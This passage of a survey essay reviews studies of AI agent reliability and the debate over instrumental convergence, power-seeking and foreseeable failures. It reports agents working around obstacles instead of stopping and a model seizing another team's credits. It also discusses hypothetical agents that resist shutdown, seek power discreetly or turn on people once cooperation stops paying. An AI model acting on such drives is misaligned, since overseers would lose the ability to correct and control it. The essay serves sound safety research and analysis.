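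*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding that models are more erratic when they reason for longer. Even for a single question, a short line of reasoning may lead to only one or two answers, whereas a long one could justify any of the possible answers. The rise would then come from the questions rather than from anything special about the models. Splitting the answers at the median length doesn't rule this out. The correlation is still useful for prediction, since an engineer can treat an unusually long run as a warning whatever its cause. But anyone who claims that longer reasoning makes a model erratic has to explain why raising the reasoning budget mostly made models slightly less erratic.

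*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that a single number combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. The cloud agent could vary between runs because it sometimes misreads a label or loses an instruction. Both would add to its variance, but a clearer label would fix only the first.

### Two years of agents, tested five times each

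In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) measured consistency in a different way and on newer models. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which require browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline customer service requests. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24.

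The researchers borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the model to choose its most likely output, which removes the deliberate randomness from its text. Some variation still remains, because tiny differences in how busy servers carry out calculations can change a word and therefore everything after it.

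| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have similar results, actions and costs | They ran each task five times. |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when conditions change slightly | They reworded instructions, changed data formats and made some tool calls fail. |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | They asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. |
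| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the harm is | Another AI model reviewed records of its work. |

"Predictability" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, because only the agent itself makes the forecasts. The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

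Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. This may be because a customer service system allows only a limited set of actions, whereas an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways. Most models handled failed tool calls and changed data formats well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers merely reworded the instruction. Newer models broke fewer safety rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

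The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. An engineer might therefore be able to predict that the cloud agent will list servers, read bills and move files, but not which it will do first.

### Two measures of the same three agents

For each task, Rabanser and colleagues calculate outcome consistency from the success rate $p$. They divide the variance by the largest value it can have, which is 0.25, and subtract the result from 1:

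$$1 - \frac{p(1-p)}{0.25} = (2p-1)^2$$

The agent that always fails has a consistency of 1, the agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and the agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. The table also includes a fourth agent, which succeeds once in ten attempts.

| Success rate | Error-incoherence | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
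| 90% | 0.9 | 0.64 |

Outcome consistency measures how alike an agent's runs are, whether they succeed or fail, so an agent that succeeds 10% of the time gets the same score as one that succeeds 90% of the time. Error-incoherence measures how much of an agent's error comes from variation between runs, and it gives these two agents very different scores. An agent that improves from 50% to 90% becomes both more consistent and more incoherent by these measures. A headline that capable agents are "more erratic" could therefore be true or false of the same results, depending on the measure.

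When there are many tasks, outcome consistency and error-incoherence both add information to the success rate, though neither replaces it. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their runs over ten tasks. The first always succeeds on six tasks and always fails on the other four, so its outcome consistency is 1 and its error-incoherence is 0. The second succeeds 60% of the time on every task, so its outcome consistency is 0.04 and its error-incoherence is 0.6. The engineer can keep the first agent away from the four tasks it can't do, but she has to check all of the second agent's work.

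Rabanser and colleagues use a similar comparison to answer the objection that reliability is just another word for capability. An agent that always succeeds is necessarily consistent, but current agents are far from always succeeding, and two with the same accuracy can be very different to work with.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs, which fits the argument that capability makes an agent's actions harder to predict. But part of the result may again come from how consistency is calculated, since an agent that fails a task every time has perfect outcome consistency. Some models became more consistent on the hardest GAIA tasks, and the researchers think this was probably because the models failed so regularly.

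Five runs are also too few to measure consistency on a single task. An agent that truly succeeds half the time can't succeed in exactly half of five runs, so it can never get the score of 0 that it deserves. With $K$ runs, the expected score is

$$(2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

which comes to 0.2 for this agent. For the agent that succeeds nine times in ten, it is 0.71 instead of 0.64. The published scores therefore make agents look somewhat more consistent than they are, and the most erratic ones gain most. This matters less for comparisons between models than for the scores themselves. An earlier version of the paper also contained a mistake in the calculation of outcome consistency, which readers spotted and the researchers corrected.

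### Whether agents know when they will fail

Erratic failures would be easier to manage if an agent could identify which of its results were likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measured two separate skills, calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent's confidence matches its success rate, so it succeeds on 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures. The researchers measured it by taking every pair of one success and one failure and calculating how often the agent had been more confident about the success. An agent that assigned its confidence ratings at random would score 0.5 on average.

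An agent can be well calibrated without being able to tell its successes from its failures. Suppose a cloud agent does ten jobs, rates its confidence in each at 70%, and gets seven right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are all the same, so they don't help an engineer find the three jobs that went wrong.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones. Every model was still badly overconfident on the airline tasks, and for most of them, discarding the least confident results raised accuracy no more than discarding results at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

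This makes it less useful for a company to tell an agent to ask for help when it is unsure. If the agent is just as confident about deleting the backups as about deleting an empty folder, it will ask about both or neither. However, the researchers asked agents how confident they were only after the work was done, and an agent might be better or worse at noticing doubt before it acts.

### Evidence from newer models

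Developers have since replaced all the models in both studies. Hägele and colleagues did their research in summer 2025, on models far less capable than current ones. The newest models in the Princeton tests are from spring 2026. One of them, GPT-5.5, completed 62.8% of tasks on one benchmark, with an overall consistency of 0.61, and 79.5% on the other, with an overall consistency of 0.84, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Both consistency figures also include similarity in actions and costs, so they can't be converted into success rates per task.

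Both studies are also limited to tasks whose answers a computer can check, which excludes much of the work people give to agents. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold for each benchmark, and other scaffolds might give different results. Removing the deliberate randomness from the models' output may also have made them look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. The Princeton researchers warn that an agent can score well on consistency, robustness and calibration while pursuing goals its user doesn't share.

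No one seems to have published a repeat of the error-incoherence measurements on newer models, and later studies of related questions have had mixed results. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents answering questions took between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions in ten runs, and inconsistency predicted failure. That fits the Princeton finding that agents vary in how they go about a task, and it means the engineer can treat inconsistency as another warning sign.

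*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) looked for contradictions within a single explanation. Agents had to choose between waiting and eating, and the researchers counted an explanation as contradictory if it supported both. Among agents that failed, the share of such explanations rose from 0.43% in the quarter with the least dense reasoning to 1.89% in the quarter with the densest. This resembles the finding about longer reasoning, but the correlation was tiny (0.04), and an agent that weighs both options carefully may well say something good about each. An agent can also contradict itself in the same way in every run, in which case its errors would be consistent.

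A more recent model than any that Hägele and colleagues tested failed in a consistent way at poker. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 played 150 hands and explained each decision by estimating its chances, restating the rule it should follow and then applying it. It departed from the recommended action in 38% of the decisions that the researchers could analyse. No single cause explained most of these errors, and in some the model misapplied a rule it had just stated correctly. Yet the errors were "uniform in direction". An opponent who knew only that direction could have predicted the mistakes well enough to profit from them, even though the variety of causes might have made the model seem erratic.

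## The argument that predictable but unwanted behaviour is the main concern

An opponent who can predict a poker agent's mistakes can win its money, but the agent's owner could use the same forecast to correct them. Some writers on AI safety expect the worst failures of advanced agents to be of this sort, with people able to foresee their general kind and suffering them anyway. The argument combines several claims:

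1. An agent's aims and incentives let people foresee the kind of thing it will do, even when they can't foresee the steps.
2. Capable agents with many different aims share some instrumental goals, meaning things that help with almost any further goal. People can therefore foresee some behaviour without knowing the exact aim.
3. Failures that come from a wrong aim push in one direction and persist, while erratic failures often undo one another.
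4. As agents become more skilful, their erratic errors shrink, but the error that comes from a wrong objective remains.
5. The main danger from highly capable agents is therefore behaviour that people could have predicted and don't want.

The engineer's guess that the cloud agent would target the backups illustrates the first claim. The next three are more open to dispute.

### Goals that many agents share

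Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) uses the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. It can't play if someone switches it off, so it will try to prevent that. It will also try to acquire resources and to stop anyone changing its goal. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) adds that if copies of the robot would play more chess, it should try to make copies.

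Omohundro also predicted that an intelligent system would treat barriers to improving itself as problems to work around. Eighteen years after he gave the talk, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported agents that worked around obstacles instead of stopping. These reports fit his forecast, but training that rewards finished tasks could produce the same behaviour without any general drive.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent will be motivated to do:

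- **Design competence.** If the designers can give the agent a stable goal of their choice, one can predict that it will pursue that goal.
- **Inheritance.** If the agent is a detailed copy of a human mind, it may keep that person's motives.
- **Convergent instrumental reasons.** Even if nobody knows the agent's final goal, one can ask what would help with most goals.

Developers can't yet rely on the first method, because they don't know exactly what aims their training produces. Bostrom intended the second for brain emulations, but language models aren't copies of anyone's brain. That leaves the third, which relies on his list of widely useful things: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He expects this method to work better for more intelligent agents, since they are more likely to recognise what would help them.

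Bostrom warns that even an agent that recognises these reasons may be hard to predict, because it could act on them in ways that don't occur to people. An engineer who doesn't know whether the cloud agent's goal is to remove waste or to minimise the bill could still guess that administrator rights would help it, but not how it would try to get them.

Yampolskiy's position is closer to this argument than his proof of unpredictability suggests. He concludes that final goals can be arbitrary but instrumental goals are universal, so people can make some predictions and build safer AI, though never perfectly safe AI. He and Bostrom agree that people can predict some of what a superintelligence will seek, but not every step it will take.

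### A model of an indifferent agent

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the claim about resources into mathematics. They divide the world into $n$ regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the value it places on the final state $s_i$ of each one:

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(s_i)$$

Suppose the agent is indifferent to region $h$, where people live, so that $U_h$ has the same value whatever happens there. The agent can still use resources from $h$ to improve the regions it does care about, and having more resources never makes its best plan worse. If the agent loses nothing overall by taking them, a plan that takes them is at least as good as one that doesn't, and it is better if the resources allow an improvement elsewhere.

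A cloud agent whose only objective is its own department's bill similarly gives no weight to other departments. In the experiment with a blocked procedure, one model took 500 credits from another team to keep its own service running.

Some writers had argued that intelligent systems would become ethical because cooperation and trade also help with almost any goal. In this model, the agent trades, but only while trading brings it more than taking the resources by force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe their theorems as mathematically simple, and the results depend heavily on the assumptions that the agent always finds the best possible plan and that the regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. The theorems show what such an agent would do, but they do not establish whether training produces agents like that.

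### From useful to pursued

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* objects that supporters of Bostrom's thesis jump from showing that power would help an agent achieve its goal to assuming or arguing that the agent will pursue power. Many office workers could reach their goals sooner by stealing a colleague's password, but most never try. Similarly, an agent might not notice an opportunity to gain power, or it might care about something that counts against taking it.

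The prediction can also be too vague to use. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the thesis but notes that in many situations an agent's options have no clear ranking by power. For example, if the cloud agent can control either the storage or the servers, we can't predict which it will choose just from knowing that it seeks power. The thesis is more useful when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because that option clearly outranks the others, but nobody has yet observed such a situation.

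Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) calls the fear of such drives misguided. Chess programs give this view some support, since they have become far better at chess than any person without trying to stop anyone switching them off. They don't try because they search only among legal chess moves. An agent that can write and run its own commands has a much wider choice of actions, which may include changing its own permissions.

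Earlier theorems showed that most possible reward functions would give an agent reason to seek power, but developers don't choose rewards at random, and an agent may not learn to pursue its reward. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) addresses this by assuming that training gives the agent a goal selected at random from all those consistent with the rewards it received. Those rewards may not determine what the agent should do when it faces shutdown in a new situation.

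For example, suppose the agent could bring about ten different outcomes, only one of which involves being switched off, and its training gives no reason to rank any of them above the others. Nine times out of ten, a goal selected at random will favour an outcome in which the agent stays on. This figure depends heavily on the assumption of random selection, and it could be far lower if training made agents much more likely to learn goals compatible with shutdown.

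*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that if developers penalise power-seeking whenever they see it, an agent might learn to seek power discreetly, because power often helps it earn rewards. Shen's small model did learn to respect its limits when the training software penalised every violation. It's much less clear what a model would learn if its developers noticed only half of the violations.

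### Errors that add up and errors that cancel

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts an agent that seeks power with a melted-down nuclear plant. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it "isn't *trying* to not get cleaned up", whereas a capable agent with a conflicting aim could work against the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith first estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from such agents by 2070 at about 5%, then raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

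Even without any resistance, errors in a consistent direction add up faster than random ones. Suppose the cloud agent misjudges the company's storage budget by $10 each night. If it is equally likely to guess too high or too low, the total error after 100 nights will typically be around $100, because most of the mistakes cancel out. If it always guesses too low, the total will be $1,000. After 10,000 nights, the total will typically be around $1,000 if the errors are random, but $100,000 if the guesses are always too low.

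But mistakes cancel out only if later ones can reverse them. If the agent deletes the only copy of a customer's records, later keeping an unnecessary copy of something else doesn't restore them. A single erratic mistake can also be a disaster if the agent controls something dangerous.

Hägele and colleagues expect something close to this. They think AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained the system to have. In their example, an AI system intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

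Hägele and colleagues argue that language models aren't naturally optimisers, meaning systems that steer towards a fixed goal. Optimisers make up a vanishingly small share of all possible systems, so developers have to train a model to behave like one. In the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers agreed that the same is true of systems with almost any interesting property. The argument therefore shows that it takes effort to make a model pursue a goal steadily. Critics replied that AI companies are making that effort, because customers want agents that can complete long and difficult jobs.

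The researcher answered that companies are trying to reduce total error and aren't specifically trying to change how much of it is erratic. On this view, the question is what the remaining errors will look like, and the argument's fourth claim is one answer. Suppose that 90 units of an agent's error are erratic and 10 come from an objective that leaves something out. If each new generation cuts the erratic part to a tenth of its previous size and nobody corrects the objective, the error changes as follows.

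| Generation | Erratic error | Error from the objective | Total | Share that is erratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| Second | 9 | 10 | 19 | 47% |
| Third | 0.9 | 10 | 10.9 | 8% |

The third agent has far less error than the first, but almost all of its remaining error is consistent. This pattern depends on the tasks staying the same. If people give each generation much harder tasks, the erratic error may not fall at all.

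Hägele and colleagues also worry about badly chosen objectives, so they agree with much of the argument about goals that developers reward by mistake. They are more sceptical that an agent will consistently pursue a goal its training never rewarded.

### Whether prediction comes before alignment

A different objection, from Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is that people can't use an agent's alignment to predict its behaviour, because they have to know what it will do to know whether it is aligned. The usual reply is that knowing an agent's goal is enough, just as people can know that a game program aims to win without foreseeing its next move. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this reply assumes what it needs to show.

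An agent's goal might just be a summary of what it tends to do, as when we say that rabbits want carrots because they eat them. Saying "this agent doesn't want to hurt people" would then be a prediction of its behaviour, so it couldn't also be evidence for that prediction. If the goal is instead something the agent learned in training, nobody can look it up directly.

People can predict an agent's instrumental goals without knowing its final goal, which makes its behaviour partly predictable. The robot that might value either red squares or red ground needs a charged battery in both cases, so its owners can predict that it will look for a charger, but not what it will do with a pot of red paint. Instrumental goals help to predict only the behaviour that the possible aims have in common, and the most important behaviour may depend on which aim the agent has.

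People can also make an agent safer without predicting its goals. The engineer can remove the cloud agent's permission to delete backups whether or not she expects the agent to delete them. She still has to predict that the restriction will hold, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed how such a prediction can fail.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat safety as something people must know in advance. If an advanced system turned out to be harmless for reasons nobody had understood, they would say that it hadn't been safe to deploy. By that standard, prediction comes first in showing that an agent is safe. But an agent's aims affect what it does whether or not anyone can identify them, so a wrong aim can still be the main reason an agent is dangerous.

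### A thousand copies of one agent

Safety engineers could raise a more practical objection, since they generally prefer failures they can foresee. An electrical fuse is useful because it fails predictably. If the cloud agent deletes unprotected backups every time, the company can lock the backups once to prevent further deletions. An agent that damages something different each month seems much harder to guard against.

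This is a good objection when people know what sets off the failure. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 copies of the cloud agent every night, one for each customer, and each copy has a 1% chance of deleting its customer's backups. If the copies fail independently, about 10 customers lose their backups each night. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the number usually strays from its average, is

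$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 3.1$$

Now suppose the copies fail only when they receive a certain kind of billing notice, which they all misread and respond to by deleting the backups. Each night, the cloud company has a 1% chance of sending this notice to everyone. The average is still 10 failures a night, but on any given night either all 1,000 copies fail or none do.

| | Independent failures | Shared trigger |
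|---|---|---|
| Average failures per night | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 99.5 |
| Chance that no copy fails | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that every copy fails | practically zero | 1% |
| Chance that 300 tests on one night reveal the fault | 95% | 1% |

The provider can forecast the independent failures quite well without understanding them. Fewer than one night in 500 will have more than 20 copies fail. If the failures share a trigger, the provider will probably see a long run of perfect nights followed by a disaster. Running 300 tests on one night barely helps, because they all use the same notices and so amount to a single test.

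If the provider learns about the notice, it can reproduce the fault in one run, predict exactly which nights are dangerous, and warn its customers. It still can't predict which customers the independent failures will affect. A consistent flaw is therefore easy to predict only if someone knows its trigger.

Real copies will probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If $n$ copies each fail with probability $p$, and the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$, the standard deviation is

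$$\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]}$$

With $\rho = 0$ this gives 3.1, and with $\rho = 1$ it gives 99.5. A correlation of only 0.01 gives 10.4, more than three times the value with no correlation. The effect would be hard to notice in a pair of agents but would matter a great deal to a provider that runs a thousand.

A trigger can also depend on what the agent expects to gain. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It might cooperate with people while that helps it calculate more digits, then turn against them as soon as it expects to do better without them. People couldn't tell from years of good behaviour when that would happen. If thousands of copies had the same goal and the same information, many might turn against people at the same time.

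An agent can also respond to attempts to control it, which a fuse can't. A lock protects the backups from an agent that deletes whatever it can easily reach, but a more capable agent may look for a way around the lock. Foreseeing the agent's aim then helps less, because the engineer also has to foresee its method.

### What each view means for testing and design

If consistent failures are the main concern, it makes sense to test agents in many different situations. Suppose an agent always fails in 1% of situations and never in the rest, and a tester has time for 1,000 runs. If she repeats one randomly chosen situation 1,000 times, she has a 1% chance of finding the fault. If she tries 1,000 different situations once each, she is almost certain to find it. Varying the situations is no worse even if failures are random, because with a 1% chance of failure on every run, she would almost certainly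 see one using either method.

She still needs to repeat some tests to learn whether a failure happens every time or only occasionally. She also has to think of the right situations to test, and lists of instrumental goals can help. For example, she could give the cloud agent a chance to gain extra permissions, or tell it that a different system will replace it tomorrow. Bad behaviour would help the agent in these situations, which an ordinary test of its billing skills would leave out.

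The two views also lead to different designs. A company can guard against erratic failures by having several copies of an agent check one another's plans and by making actions easy to undo. It would need to correct the agent's objective and remove unnecessary permissions to guard against consistent failures. It might also use a different developer's model as a checker, though models from different developers can share flaws too.

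Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that measures like these would be enough for a system with general intelligence. They say that training a model on human feedback doesn't make it more predictable, because nobody knows whether what it learns will carry over to real use. If the prediction problem can't be solved, they want safety research to focus on preventing people from building such systems. That would require telling dangerous research from harmless research, which they expect to be difficult.

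### Foreseeability and responsibility

The dispute also matters for legal responsibility. In negligence cases, common-law courts usually ask whether a defendant could reasonably have foreseen the general kind of harm, rather than the exact way it happened. If the cloud agent deletes a customer's records, its provider may therefore gain little by showing that nobody could have predicted the command it used. A court could ask whether the provider should have known that an agent allowed to delete data and told to save money might delete something important.

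The legal scholar Bathaee, whom Yampolskiy quotes, fears that unpredictable AI will make it hard for the law to deter harm, and that its users will leave others to bear that harm. This worry is less serious if the argument about predictable behaviour is right, because people could often have foreseen the kind of harm. If most failures are erratic, there is a stronger case for strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm even if they weren't careless.

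An insurer would care more about whether the failures happen together. It could cover the 1,000 independent copies by setting aside enough for about 20 losses a night, without knowing which customers will need the money. The shared trigger would cost the same on average, but the insurer would need enough for 1,000 losses at once. Failures that nobody can foresee individually can therefore be easier to insure than a consistent flaw that nobody has found.

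An experiment with a vending machine produced both foreseeable and surprising failures. *Regulating AI Agents* describes how Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked. It also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A shopkeeper might have foreseen that customers would talk a helpful assistant into discounts, but it would be much harder to blame anyone for not foreseeing that it would offer to deliver products in person.

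*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the European Union's AI Act suits AI agents poorly because it assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment. The EU has delayed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Even if a harm was foreseeable, it may be unclear who should have foreseen it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person in 2030 who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent creates 17 copies of itself and works with systems from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using nearby networks, including a defence contractor's. By then, some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved part of the plan.

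Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, owned by people but run by AI agents, that would sign each of its actions with a digital certificate. Investigators could trace a harmful action to the owners, who might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. The company could also lose money for breaking the law. Arbel and colleagues expect the agents running it to avoid such losses, since agents need money and computing power for almost any goal.

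Their proposal relies on an instrumental goal that Omohundro considered dangerous, the interest in resources, to give agents a reason to obey the law. It would work less well on an agent whose failures served no goal, since a fine can't deter a mistake that the agent didn't choose. An agent that could hide its actions might also try to avoid detection instead of obeying.

### Where the sides really differ

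Almost nobody in this debate thinks people can foresee every step of a highly capable agent, and even Yampolskiy thinks they can foresee something about its goals. One disagreement is about what training produces. The argument is much stronger if agents learn stable aims that extend to situations outside their training, because instrumental goals then become a useful guide to what they will do. If agents instead learn many separate habits, as Hägele and colleagues suggest with their example of a distracted power-plant operator, instrumental goals will be a much weaker guide.

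The sides also make different guesses about whether agents will improve faster than people give them harder work. If they do, erratic errors will become a smaller problem. The problem could grow instead if companies respond to every improvement by assigning longer jobs with fewer checks. Both forecasts could be right for different kinds of work, since an agent that handles routine bills perfectly may still be erratic when it runs a whole company.

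Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum disagree with the others mainly about how good a forecast has to be. A rough prediction that the cloud agent will seek more permissions is enough to justify restricting its permissions. But no list of instrumental goals provides the provable margin of error that Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want for a system that could end human life. Someone could accept the whole argument about predictable behaviour and still agree with them that people can't predict such a system well enough to build it.
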